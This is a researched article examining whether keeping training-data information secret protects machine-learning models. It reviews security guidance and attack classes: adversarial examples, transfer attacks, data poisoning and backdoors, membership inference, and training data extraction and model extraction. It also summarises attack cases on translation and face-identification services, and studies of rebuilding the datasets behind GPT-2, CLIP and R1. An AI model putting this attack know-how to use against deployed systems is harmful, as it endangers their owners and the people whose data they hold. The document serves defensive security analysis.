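# Public training data and the limits of keeping dataset information confidential

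## What is dataset confidentiality meant to protect against?

Dataset confidentiality means withholding information about the data used to train a machine-learning model. Security agencies recommend it, reasoning that an attacker who knows a model's training data can prepare better attacks on the model. This advice fits poorly with current practice, because many models, including nearly all large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), are trained largely on material that anyone can download.

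A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that recognises road signs, a developer collects photographs, labels each with the right answer and runs a training algorithm on them. For each photograph, the algorithm predicts a label, measures how far the prediction is from the right answer, and adjusts a large set of numbers so that the next prediction is slightly closer. After many passes, the developer saves these numbers, called the model weights. The weights and the code together make up the model. Language models are trained the same way on text, where the right answer is the next word or fragment of a word.

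Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses a corpus, which is a large and broad collection of text or other material. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a company's customer-service logs. The training pipeline consists of the systems that collect, clean, store and feed in the data, and that save the trained model.

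Data is the content a model is trained on, such as photographs and documents. Dataset information is facts about that content, such as where it came from and what the developer removed. A developer can keep either one secret without the other. For example, a hospital can announce that it trained a model on its own chest X-rays without releasing the X-rays. A company can also train on Wikipedia, which is public, without disclosing that it did.

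Much official guidance concerns the data files. *Joint Guidance*, which NCSC New Zealand wrote with the US National Security Agency and other partners, concentrates on sensitive, proprietary or mission-critical data. Public data, which anyone can obtain as a packaged dataset or collect from the web, falls largely outside that concern. It may still be under copyright or contain personal details, and a developer still has to guard the working copy against tampering. But nobody can make public data confidential again, so the developer can hide only the dataset information.

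### Four levels of dataset information

A developer that says "We do not disclose our training data" may be keeping quite different things secret. These secrets can be separated by how much detail each would reveal. The examples below are invented. A surrogate model is one that an attacker builds or downloads to stand in for the target model while preparing an attack.

| Level | Example | Possible use to an attacker |
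|---|---|---|
| Sources | English Wikipedia and a set of news sites | Shows where to get similar data for a surrogate, and which sites to tamper with |
| Version or collection date | The Wikipedia copy of 1 March | Allows an exact copy in place of a similar one, and shows when a planted edit must be live |
| Proportions and filters | Wikipedia counted three times, pages under 200 words dropped | Brings a surrogate's training mix closer to the target's, and shows what planted text must look like to survive cleaning |
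| Individual records | One named patient's letter is in the set | Exposes a fact about that person, even if no further attack follows |

In the training video *AI and machine learning*, part of a course on threat modelling, the instructor identifies sources and filters as the details that an attacker might use to design attacks. When the data is public, information at one level can also reveal information at another. Anyone who knows the sources, the version and the exact filtering rules can, in principle, work out the list of records without seeing the developer's files. They cannot do this with a hospital's private archive, because knowing the source does not give them access to its records.

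### The attacks

Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. What the attacker knows can include information about the training data. CyBOK's *Security and Privacy of AI* (2023), a guide from a project that collects the field's established knowledge, describes a "perfect-knowledge" attacker whose knowledge includes information about the original training data. How much this knowledge helps depends on the attack. The threats in *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), fall under evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy, and the privacy attacks include several types with different aims.

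An evasion attack is an input crafted to make a finished model fail. The best-studied kind is the adversarial example. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* to an image *x* that makes the model mislabel *x* + *δ*, without changing any colour value by more than a limit *ε*. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, set *ε* at 8/255 for one collection of small images, so each colour value could move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, a change a person does not see.

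An attacker needs a model to find *δ*. If they have the target's weights, they can calculate *δ* directly, and if they can query the target, they can search for it by trial and error. If they can do neither, they find *δ* on a surrogate model and hope that the target makes the same mistake, which is called a transfer attack. Knowing the target's training data can help here because a surrogate trained on the same examples is likely to share more of the target's errors.

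In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training data before the model is trained on it, so that the model misbehaves either generally or only when a chosen trigger appears in the input (a backdoor). An attacker who knows the data sources and the collection date knows where to plant malicious material and by when.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. One common approach compares the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on similar records from outside the training set. Knowing where the training data came from helps an attacker choose plausible records to test and suitable records to compare them with. The harm can be considerable when membership itself reveals something sensitive. For example, if a model was trained only on the records of patients at an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was included reveals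 their diagnosis.

In training data extraction, an attacker gets the model to reproduce text or images from its training set. An attacker who knows the sources can give the model the opening lines of a document that is probably in the set and check the continuation against the original.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or weights by querying it. The attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. Knowing the training data helps the attacker choose inputs that will produce informative outputs. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, which is also an ordinary engineering technique when the stronger model's owner agrees to it.

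Dataset secrecy serves two purposes. The first is to withhold information that could help an attacker carry out evasion, poisoning or model extraction. The second is to protect the data itself, or facts about it, which are the target in membership inference and often in training data extraction. The person harmed by those attacks may be a patient or an author who has no say in what the developer publishes. Secrecy may be worth having for the second purpose even if it fails at the first.

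### The advice to reveal little

The British guidance goes back at least to 2022, when the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* included the heading "Minimise an adversary's knowledge", which is principle 1.3 in the current edition. The NCSC reasons that attackers often begin with reconnaissance, and that "publishing too much information about model performance, architectures and training data" can help them. Its worked example, however, concerns a parent model rather than a dataset. A company discloses that it fine-tuned a particular open-source model, and an attacker downloads the same parent, develops an attack on it and uses it against the company's version, without needing to know what data either model was trained on.

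The NCSC advises developers to weigh the benefits of sharing information against the risks, rather than withhold everything, and to review whatever they plan to publish, from marketing material and privacy policies to academic papers. It warns that information on open-source datasets may be useful to adversaries, but acknowledges that details of many models in operation may already be public because much of the field grew out of academic research and its culture of sharing. An open-source dataset is useful to attackers because they can download it, which also means that a developer who used it can keep confidential only which dataset it was.

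MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, goes into more detail. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and of measures against them, which MITRE still updates. Two of the measures bear on datasets, and they follow the line between information and files fairly closely:

- "Limit Public Release of Information" covers technical facts about the AI systems in an organisation's products. MITRE extends it to researchers' names, office locations and department structures, from which an outsider might infer the datasets in use.
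- "Limit Model Artifact Release" covers the things themselves: data, algorithms, architectures and saved copies of models, whether the organisation uses them in production or they merely resemble what it uses.

According to MITRE, releasing less information makes it harder to build an accurate "proxy model", its term for a surrogate, and withholding a dataset makes it harder to target production models that learned from "the same or similar data". MITRE adds that a published dataset can itself become a target for poisoning. These mechanisms are plausible, but MITRE lists no references under either measure, so how much protection they provide is a matter of judgement. MITRE's description of how attackers collect public datasets also weakens the case somewhat. It notes that data merely representative of the victim's may be valuable, and an attacker who can use such data does not need confirmation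 from the developer.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software flaws, includes a control called #DISCRETE in *General controls*, part of its AI Exchange. The control reads "Minimize access to technical details that could help attackers." It aims to make successful attacks less likely by giving attackers less information for selecting and tailoring their methods. OWASP suggests treating technical details like any other asset, with an owner and a classification, and considering the risk before publishing technical articles. The text of the control does not mention datasets. OWASP adds that developers must weigh it against another control, #AI TRANSPARENCY, which may call for more openness.

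HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security practices, has turned the advice into a conditional requirement, citing OWASP and MITRE among its sources. It includes the requirement in an assessment only when the technical architectures of the organisation's models are confidential, so an organisation running a well-known public architecture does not have to meet it. The condition concerns architectures, but it is also fair to ask whether a developer's datasets are confidential.

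### Why a dataset makes a poor key

Cryptographers avoid relying on the secrecy of a system's design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. He reasoned that armies lose equipment and soldiers change sides, so the enemy will learn the design sooner or later. If only a short key has to stay secret, the army can recover from a leak by changing the key.

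A textbook chapter on machine-learning security from Fanshawe College, in Ontario, lists training data first among the things an adversary may know, ahead of the learning algorithm. It advises assuming as little as possible about which details can stay entirely private.

A dataset is poorly suited to being the key, the one part of a system that stays secret while everything else is open, because it is hard to replace. A user can change a leaked password in a minute, but a developer cannot change the data that an existing model was trained on. The developer would have to train again on different data, which is expensive and produces a different model. The NCSC notes that a retrained model may give quite different results and says developers should treat it as new. The replacement data would also probably come from the same few large public sources.

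Another problem is that no one can list everyone who has a copy of a public corpus, unlike a key, which typically only two parties share. The publisher has a copy of the corpus, and so does everyone who downloaded it, including rival developers who trained their own models on it. The NCSC tells developers to manage datasets and models as separate assets, since one dataset may be used to train many models. A disclosure about one of those models can therefore hint at what the others were trained on.

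Dataset confidentiality also differs from encryption because a partly correct guess can be useful to an attacker. With a good cipher, a guess at the key that gets nine digits out of ten right decrypts nothing. But if representative data is valuable to an attacker, as MITRE holds, then being roughly right about a dataset's sources may be enough.

Secrecy can still be useful. Kerckhoffs objected to *depending* on a secret design, but a defender can keep a design secret without depending on it, and doing so may slow an attacker down. Fenaux and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that obscurity can help. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image-classification models, with and without defences against adversarial examples, and varied whether the attacker's surrogate was defended too. Attackers did better when their choice matched the defender's. Against undefended targets, attacks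 from undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by about 49 percentage points more than attacks from the best defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and by about 25 points more on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Against defended targets, a defended surrogate worked better, but only by about 5 points and 2 points. Keeping quiet about the defence could therefore help, because an attacker who guessed wrong would do much less damage to an undefended model and slightly less to a defended one.

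That experiment kept secret whether the model had a defence, but not which dataset was used. The researchers drew surrogates and targets from models for the same image collection, and they justify their focus on transfer attacks partly on the grounds that such attacks need only training data, which typically comes from public sources. The result therefore supports the general claim that obscurity can make attacks harder, but in a setting where the dataset was already known.

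### Compensating controls

When an organisation cannot apply a security measure, practitioners look for a compensating control, a different measure that should give comparable protection. For example, a hospital with a scanner too old to receive software updates can move it to a separate network that only two workstations can access. This leaves the scanner's flaws in place but prevents most attackers from reaching them.

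A developer who trained on public data cannot make that data secret, but it can control who has access to its own copy and to the model. MITRE recommends both, advising organisations to open training data only to approved users, limit internal access to production models and require outside users to prove their identity. MITRE does not present these measures as substitutes for secrecy, and whether they can serve as substitutes depends on the attack. For example, restricting access to the developer's copy of Wikipedia stops an intruder from altering that copy, but it does not stop an attacker from training a surrogate model, because the attacker can download Wikipedia directly. The developer can also limit how often each user may query the model, but MITRE cautions that such limits may not protect against attacks that need few queries or that run against an offline model, and a transfer attack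 does both.

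## How much training data is public?

As far as outsiders can tell, most of the text used to pretrain large language models is public. Companies that train models for their own business, for instance to flag suspicious payments, rely much less on public data. The evidence on language models comes mainly from a few developers who publish all their training data, and the evidence on company models from a survey of practitioners.

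The NCSC, the British agency that advises revealing little about training data, assumes that language models learn from the web. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a blog post the agency published in 2023, Martin R described their training data as "typically scraped from the open internet in truly vast amounts". Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that almost all foundation models (large models that others adapt for many uses) learn from publicly available data, which developers either download as existing datasets or collect with their own crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save them.

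### The main public sources

The largest public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit that has saved copies of web pages for well over a decade and lets anyone download them. Wikipedia is tiny by comparison, but it is clean and factual, and a developer can download all of it at once. Public code repositories, mostly on the hosting site GitHub, supply computer programs. A developer can also download a packaged corpus, in which someone else has already extracted the text and removed spam and duplicates.

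Developers use these sources partly because nothing else is big enough. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on 40 gigabytes of web text. That is roughly 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) at the conversion rate in *What Survives a Loop* (2026), a paper that compares older models' training sets. Olmo 3, a fully documented model from 2025, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about 600 times as many. Very few organisations own anything close to that much writing.

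Public data is also cheap to obtain but expensive to clean. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. Using a corpus that someone else has cleaned avoids much of the processing cost. Researchers have another reason to use such a corpus. If two teams train on the same data, any difference between their models probably comes from their methods.

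### A fully documented training set

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released Olmo 3 together with its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists how many tokens from each source remained after cleaning and how many went into the pretraining mix.

| Source | Tokens after cleaning | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
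|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers from arXiv, with their formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
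| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The mathematics pages also come from Common Crawl, which brings its share of the mix to almost 79%. Ai2 repeated the code, mathematics and arXiv papers, so they take up more tokens in the mix than in the cleaned data. Wikipedia, the source people tend to think of first, makes up a negligible share.

Some of this data was not available as a package beforehand. Ai2 gathered the PDFs with its own crawler, which respected websites' instructions to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls, and ended up with 238 million unique documents. This material was public before Ai2 published it, since anyone with a similar crawler could have gathered much the same documents, but rivals would have had to collect it themselves.

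The team began cleaning with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, unsuitable length and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A final pass that deleted repeated passages left 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the original number. A developer who says only "we used Common Crawl" therefore omits a lot of information about the dataset. Islam and Zaman (2026) make the same point in *What Carries Forward*, a study of how model makers document pretraining. They note that readers cannot tell from a source's name which material the developer selected or how they transformed it.

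Olmo 3 is one model, and a small one by the standards of the leading laboratories. Ettinger and colleagues describe its sources as largely the same types that other open projects use, so it is a fair guide to those projects. It is a weaker guide to commercial models. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen 3, a model of similar size, on about six times as many tokens and has not published that data.

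### Other open corpora and models

Several other corpora are in the same range. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) cites Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus from Ai2 and its collaborators, and Nemotron-CC, which Nvidia refined from Common Crawl. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, held about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text when it came out in 2024. The Common Pile, released in 2025, is smaller, at about 8 terabytes, because it includes only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. Most public corpora include a great deal of copyrighted text.

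Developers continue to release fully open models. Apertus, a Swiss project, published a new version in October 2026. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the smaller model was trained on about 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio, and the larger one on about 2 trillion. At the end of November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small models with their training code and intermediate versions. But the Apertus team writes that fully open models are becoming rarer as development grows more complex and expensive, and that they still trail comparable open-weight models.

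An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer discloses the training data. Usually the developer does not disclose it. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 criteria about pretraining. They used a language model for the first pass and then checked every score themselves. The 14 fully open entries met 16.07 criteria on average, and the 27 open-weight entries met 5.19. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, since releasing data and code is part of what makes a project fully open. The individual criteria are more informative. Of the 27 open-weight entries:

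- 23 gave the size of the training data
- 5 explained how the developer acquired it
- 1 named the main public datasets
- none broke the data down by subject area.

These developers typically disclose how much data they used but not what it was. Meta has disclosed less about its sources since the first Llama model, for which it named them and gave the proportion of each. For Llama 2, it also disclosed less about the processing. For Llama 3.1, it described the processing again but gave only broad categories of data instead of named sources.

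### What the leading laboratories add

The companies behind the strongest models also train on data that outsiders cannot download. Wan and colleagues describe four kinds:

- text that companies license from news publishers and online platforms, under contracts whose terms are mostly unknown
- data from people using the company's own products, such as conversations with a chatbot
- examples that the company pays people to write, often through specialist contractors
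- synthetic data, which a model generates.

The *Index* scores companies on how much they disclose about themselves and their main models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Twelve indicators concern where the data came from, and the companies met 31% of these on average. Five more concern the data itself, including its size, its languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine it. The companies met 15% of these on average, the lowest share for any topic, and eight companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, met none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported on many licensing deals.

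The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. That drop probably overstates the change, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter. But Islam and Zaman used the same criteria throughout and also found no general improvement. In the 24 pairs of successive releases they compared, the later release scored lower in 11, higher in six and the same in seven.

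With so little disclosed, nobody outside these companies can say what share of a leading model's training data is public. Public text probably still makes up most of the pretraining data, because it is hard to obtain trillions of tokens from other sources. But a source's share of the tokens does not necessarily reflect its importance. After pretraining Olmo 3, Ai2 trained it on another 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. About 58% of these tokens were synthetic, including questions that models wrote from Wikipedia articles and worked reasoning from other developers' models. That stage was under 2% of the size of pretraining, yet Ettinger and colleagues warn that exercises and model answers of this sort tend to have an outsized effect on test results. If the same holds at the leading laboratories, the small private portion of their data may account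 for much of what sets their models apart.

The private portion may also be growing. Wan and colleagues write that developers have nearly run out of public data, and that newer training methods depend less on the web. But synthetic data is not always private. Ai2 published all the synthetic data it used in that stage, so anyone can now train on it.

### Why developers keep quiet

Companies rarely explain why they withhold information about their training data. OpenAI gave reasons in 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out how the company had built the dataset, along with the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The report cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It did not explain how keeping the data secret would make GPT-4 safer, or claim that secrecy would make the model harder for attackers to fool.

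Legal exposure is another likely reason, although companies have little incentive to say so. A developer that lists its sources helps copyright holders identify possible claims. Wan and colleagues argue that current lawsuits discourage disclosure for this reason, and they note that Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. They cite competition mainly to explain secrecy about computing power, where companies may see their investment as an advantage. The same reasoning applies to a dataset that cost millions of dollars to clean.

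Seven companies declined to take part in the *Index*, and some gave reasons. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. That reason is hard to reconcile with the results, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

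IBM met every indicator on data while working under much the same laws as its American rivals. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on what a company chooses to do. This choice may have been easier for IBM than for OpenAI or Google, because IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and its customers may ask for this information. The large laboratories' silence is poor evidence that dataset secrecy works as a security measure, because they would have reason to withhold this information even if secrecy did not improve security. They also cannot withhold everything, because the European Union and other jurisdictions now require certain disclosures.

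### Models that companies train for themselves

Most organisations that use machine learning do not build foundation models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run between April and July 2023, of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. Both percentages are of the whole sample, including people who skipped the question.

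That question was about access to the data files. A separate one asked what fraction of the training data came from public sources such as the internet, and 30.3% of the whole sample answered "none". The researchers then looked only at participants whose data outsiders could not access:

| Share of training data from public sources | Share of participants with inaccessible data |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
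| 1–5% | 6.6% |
| 5–10% | 9.1% |
| 10–15% | 4.1% |
| 25–50% | 5% |
| 50–75% | 7.4% |
| More than 75% | 10% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because participants could also answer "less than 1%" or "I don't know". The paper does not give the size of this group, but it must be smaller than the 71.6% above. If it were that large, the people in it who used no public data would make up about 34% of the whole sample, but only 30.3% gave that answer.

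For nearly half of this group, the argument that secrecy is pointless because the data is public does not apply at all. About one in six kept a dataset confidential even though it came mostly from public sources. Grosse and colleagues also found that companies with more mature AI projects tended to use less public data, though the correlation was weak (−0.24).

The survey is more than three years old and leans towards small, specialised models. The researchers excluded people who worked only with ready-made tools such as ChatGPT. More than half of the participants used inputs with between 10 and 1,000 features, which are single values such as a customer's age or the amount of a payment. Companies usually take such values from their own records. A survey today would probably find more people working with language models, and so more dependence on public text.

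That dependence was already evident in 2023, when 48.1% of the participants said that they fine-tuned models from third parties. For example, a bank might download an open-weight language model and fine-tune it on transcripts of customer calls. The bank could truthfully report that none of its own training data is public, even though the model learned mostly from the web. It can keep the transcripts confidential but not the pretraining corpus, and it probably does not know what that corpus contains, because few open-weight developers name their sources.

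## Can others rebuild a dataset that its developer withholds?

Outsiders have repeatedly used public sources to build substitutes for withheld datasets, though they have not recovered the original records. Models trained on the substitutes have performed about as well as the original models, and sometimes better. The best-documented cases concern a language model from 2019, an image model from 2021 and a family of reasoning models from 2025.

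### GPT-2 and OpenWebText

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because it was concerned about malicious uses. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper instead.

OpenAI also withheld the training data, called WebText, but *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described how the company had collected it. The researchers rejected Common Crawl because too much of its text was unintelligible. Instead they collected pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on each other's posts. They used only links from posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly votes for minus votes against. That gave them 45 million links. They left out links created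 after December 2017, removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, and applied "some heuristic based cleaning" that they did not describe. Slightly over 8 million documents remained.

Two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, used this description to build a substitute. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe starting from a public archive of Reddit posts and downloading the pages behind links with more than 3 upvotes. They extracted the text with one of the two tools OpenAI had used, kept only English pages, and removed Wikipedia and near-duplicates. OpenAI had not described the rest of its cleaning, so they made up their own rule and dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens. They published the result as OpenWebText.

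They then trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Most of the code came from Grover, a similar model whose developers had published its code. Google donated the computing time, which the team valued at about $50,000.

Gokaslan and colleagues compared the two models by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th of *N* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. They reported that their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most test sets, despite the differences in training data.

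The NCSC cites this replication as an example of an attack "carried out using publicly available information". AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classes it as model theft. Neither label fits well, since the students took nothing from OpenAI and did not need to query GPT-2. But OpenAI had withheld the model to prevent misuse, and a copy would work just as well for mass-producing misleading text. The MITRE ATLAS entry also overstates the result in stating that the researchers recreated the original dataset. Gokaslan and colleagues claimed only to have made a similar one, and wrote that they could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's.

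The published recipe clearly helped the students, which supports the NCSC's advice, but withholding it may not have protected GPT-2 for long. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, noting that larger language models had come out since August. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained the smallest GPT-2, about a twelfth of the size of the full model, on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. That is about as much text as WebText contained, but FineWeb does not follow the Reddit recipe.

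### CLIP, LAION and MetaCLIP

OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP scores how well a piece of text matches an image. It can therefore classify a photograph without training on labelled examples, by checking whether "a photo of a dog" fits better than "a photo of a cat". OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text, and released the trained models but not the data.

LAION, a non-profit group, released a substitute of the same size, LAION-400M, later in 2021. The group collected images and text from Common Crawl, used CLIP to score how well each pair matched, and kept the pairs that scored well. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a form of distillation, because the filter passes on some of what CLIP had learned from the hidden dataset. OpenAI had withheld the dataset, but others could use the model it released to select similar data.

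Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, took a different approach with MetaCLIP. They tried to reconstruct OpenAI's selection method from two short passages in the CLIP paper. According to these, OpenAI had searched "a variety of publicly available sources" for text containing any of 500,000 search terms, and had kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. The CLIP paper described the list of terms but left out two of the cut-offs, so Xu and colleagues estimated them:

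| Search terms | Number | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database | 86,654 | None, all included |
| Single words from English Wikipedia | 251,465 | At least 100 occurrences, as OpenAI stated |
| Word pairs that occur together unusually often | 100,646 | Estimated |
| Titles of popular Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | Estimated |

Xu and colleagues set the cut-off for word pairs to give about 100,000 entries, then filled the rest of the list with article titles. OpenAI had ranked the titles by search volume. The researchers could not find those figures, so they used page views from 26 randomly chosen days.

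OpenAI had not named its sources either, so the researchers used Common Crawl. About 1.6 billion pairs contained at least one search term. If a term appeared in fewer than 20,000 texts, all of them were selected. If it appeared in more, each text had a 20,000/*n* chance of selection through that term, where *n* was the number of texts containing it. The word "photo" had 54 million matches, so each had about a 1 in 2,700 chance of selection through that word. A pair entered the dataset if it was selected through at least one term, which produced a dataset of 400 million pairs.

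The researchers trained models on these pairs using CLIP's settings and compared them with OpenAI's models and with models trained on LAION-400M. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three model designs, ordered from least to most computation needed.

| Model design | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 65.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
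| ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

On ImageNet, MetaCLIP's data beat OpenAI's with all three designs, while LAION's data trailed OpenAI's by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. ImageNet somewhat understates how well LAION's data performs, though. Averaged over 26 tasks, LAION's data beat OpenAI's with the first two designs and lost with the third.

Further experiments showed that knowing OpenAI had limited the number of pairs per search term helped outsiders greatly, while knowing the exact limit hardly helped. A ViT-B/32 model trained on 400 million unselected English pairs from Common Crawl scored 57.4% on ImageNet. Requiring each pair to contain a search term raised the score to 60.8%, and adding the limit per term raised it to 65.5%. Changing the limit to 15,000 or 35,000 changed the score by at most 0.1 points.

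Even so, developers could get good data without following the description. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) reports 69.2% for the same design trained on DataComp-1B, an open set of 1.4 billion images. DataComp's developers also used CLIP as a filter instead of reconstructing OpenAI's method.

### Open data for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of one called R1 in January 2025, along with smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Each example contained a question, the workings and an answer. DeepSeek did not release these examples, and several groups set out to replace them. One of these groups, the Open-R1 project at the company Hugging Face, gathered questions from public forums and competition sites.

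*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) built on that work. One of the group's earlier datasets had a million examples, 600,000 of them from Open-R1. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on that dataset was the first trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's model of the same size on standard reasoning tests.

For the next version, the researchers tested each step of the process separately. They compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions, including online forums, textbooks and questions written by language models. An existing reasoning model, the teacher, then wrote the workings and answers. For each variant of the process, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on them and compared the test scores.

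Some of the choices that outsiders could not see mattered little. None of the methods for filtering out bad answers gave a significant improvement. As a teacher, QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, produced better training examples than R1, even though it scored lower on the tests. Choosing good questions mattered more, and questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mixture from eight or sixteen.

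The final dataset had 1.2 million examples. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on it, averaged 55.3% across 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's model of the same size. On competition mathematics problems from 2025, it scored 53.3% and DeepSeek's model scored 38.0%. It did slightly worse than DeepSeek's model on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 10.2% against 12.4%. These gaps do not measure data quality alone, because DeepSeek started from a different version of the underlying model.

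OpenThoughts matched DeepSeek's small fine-tuned models, a much easier target than R1 itself. Guha and colleagues note that the complete recipes for leading reasoning models are not public, and their own project did not attempt reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Their method also needs a capable, publicly available teacher model. R1 and QwQ-32B were freely available, so withholding the fine-tuning examples did little to stop others from generating their own.

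### Equivalent data and exact records

A competitor usually wants a model that performs well, so an equivalent dataset is enough, and it may be enough for an attacker too. MITRE ATLAS includes a case in which researchers read published papers to find out which datasets some online translation services used, then gathered similar ones. They also collected translations from the services and trained copies on them. Inputs they designed using the copies made the real services mistranslate words, produce vulgar text or drop sentences. In another case, a team used representative public data to build a stand-in for a commercial face-identification service. They used the stand-in to design a pattern, which they printed and used to make the real service misidentify people. Both teams could also query their targets, so they did not rely on similar data alone.

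Two models with similar overall scores can make different mistakes. In the CLIP comparison, the three ViT-B/32 models' average scores over the 26 tasks were within 2 points of each other. But on a test of recognising car models, they scored 59.7% with OpenAI's data, 70.7% with MetaCLIP and 79.2% with LAION. A transfer attack needs a surrogate model that shares the target's mistakes, so a dataset that is good enough for a competitor may still produce an imperfect surrogate.

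None of the substitutes shows which records were in the original. MetaCLIP's higher scores suggest that its data differs from OpenAI's, since repeated training runs on the same data varied by only about 0.1 points on ImageNet. OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, and MetaCLIP's pairs came from Common Crawl snapshots taken between that month and January 2023. A photographer who finds a picture in LAION-400M can tell that it was available online, but not whether OpenAI used it. Better evidence would have to come from OpenAI or from CLIP's behaviour.

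### What slowed the rebuilders

Missing details about filtering caused mismatches that the people rebuilding datasets could not fix or noticed only afterwards. Gokaslan and colleagues contacted the GPT-2 team several times to clarify details of the model and its evaluation, without success. After building OpenWebText, they examined a sample of 260,000 WebText documents that OpenAI had released, all between 40 and 1,024 tokens long. They had excluded many short documents that OpenAI would have kept, and had set no maximum length.

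Even collecting web pages involves choices that affect the result. When Xu and colleagues applied their selection method to DataComp's raw collection of 12.8 billion pairs, a billion pairs selected from it worked only about as well as 400 million from their own collection. They suspect that DataComp's software had skipped images with relative addresses, which leave out the name of the website and are common on well-made sites.

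Web pages also disappear. Large image datasets often consist of links, so each user has to download the images again. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) could recover only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million image-text pairs in a DataComp collection, or about 69%. Exact reconstruction therefore gets harder every year, even with the full list of links. Lost pages are less of an obstacle to building an equivalent dataset, because new pages can replace them.

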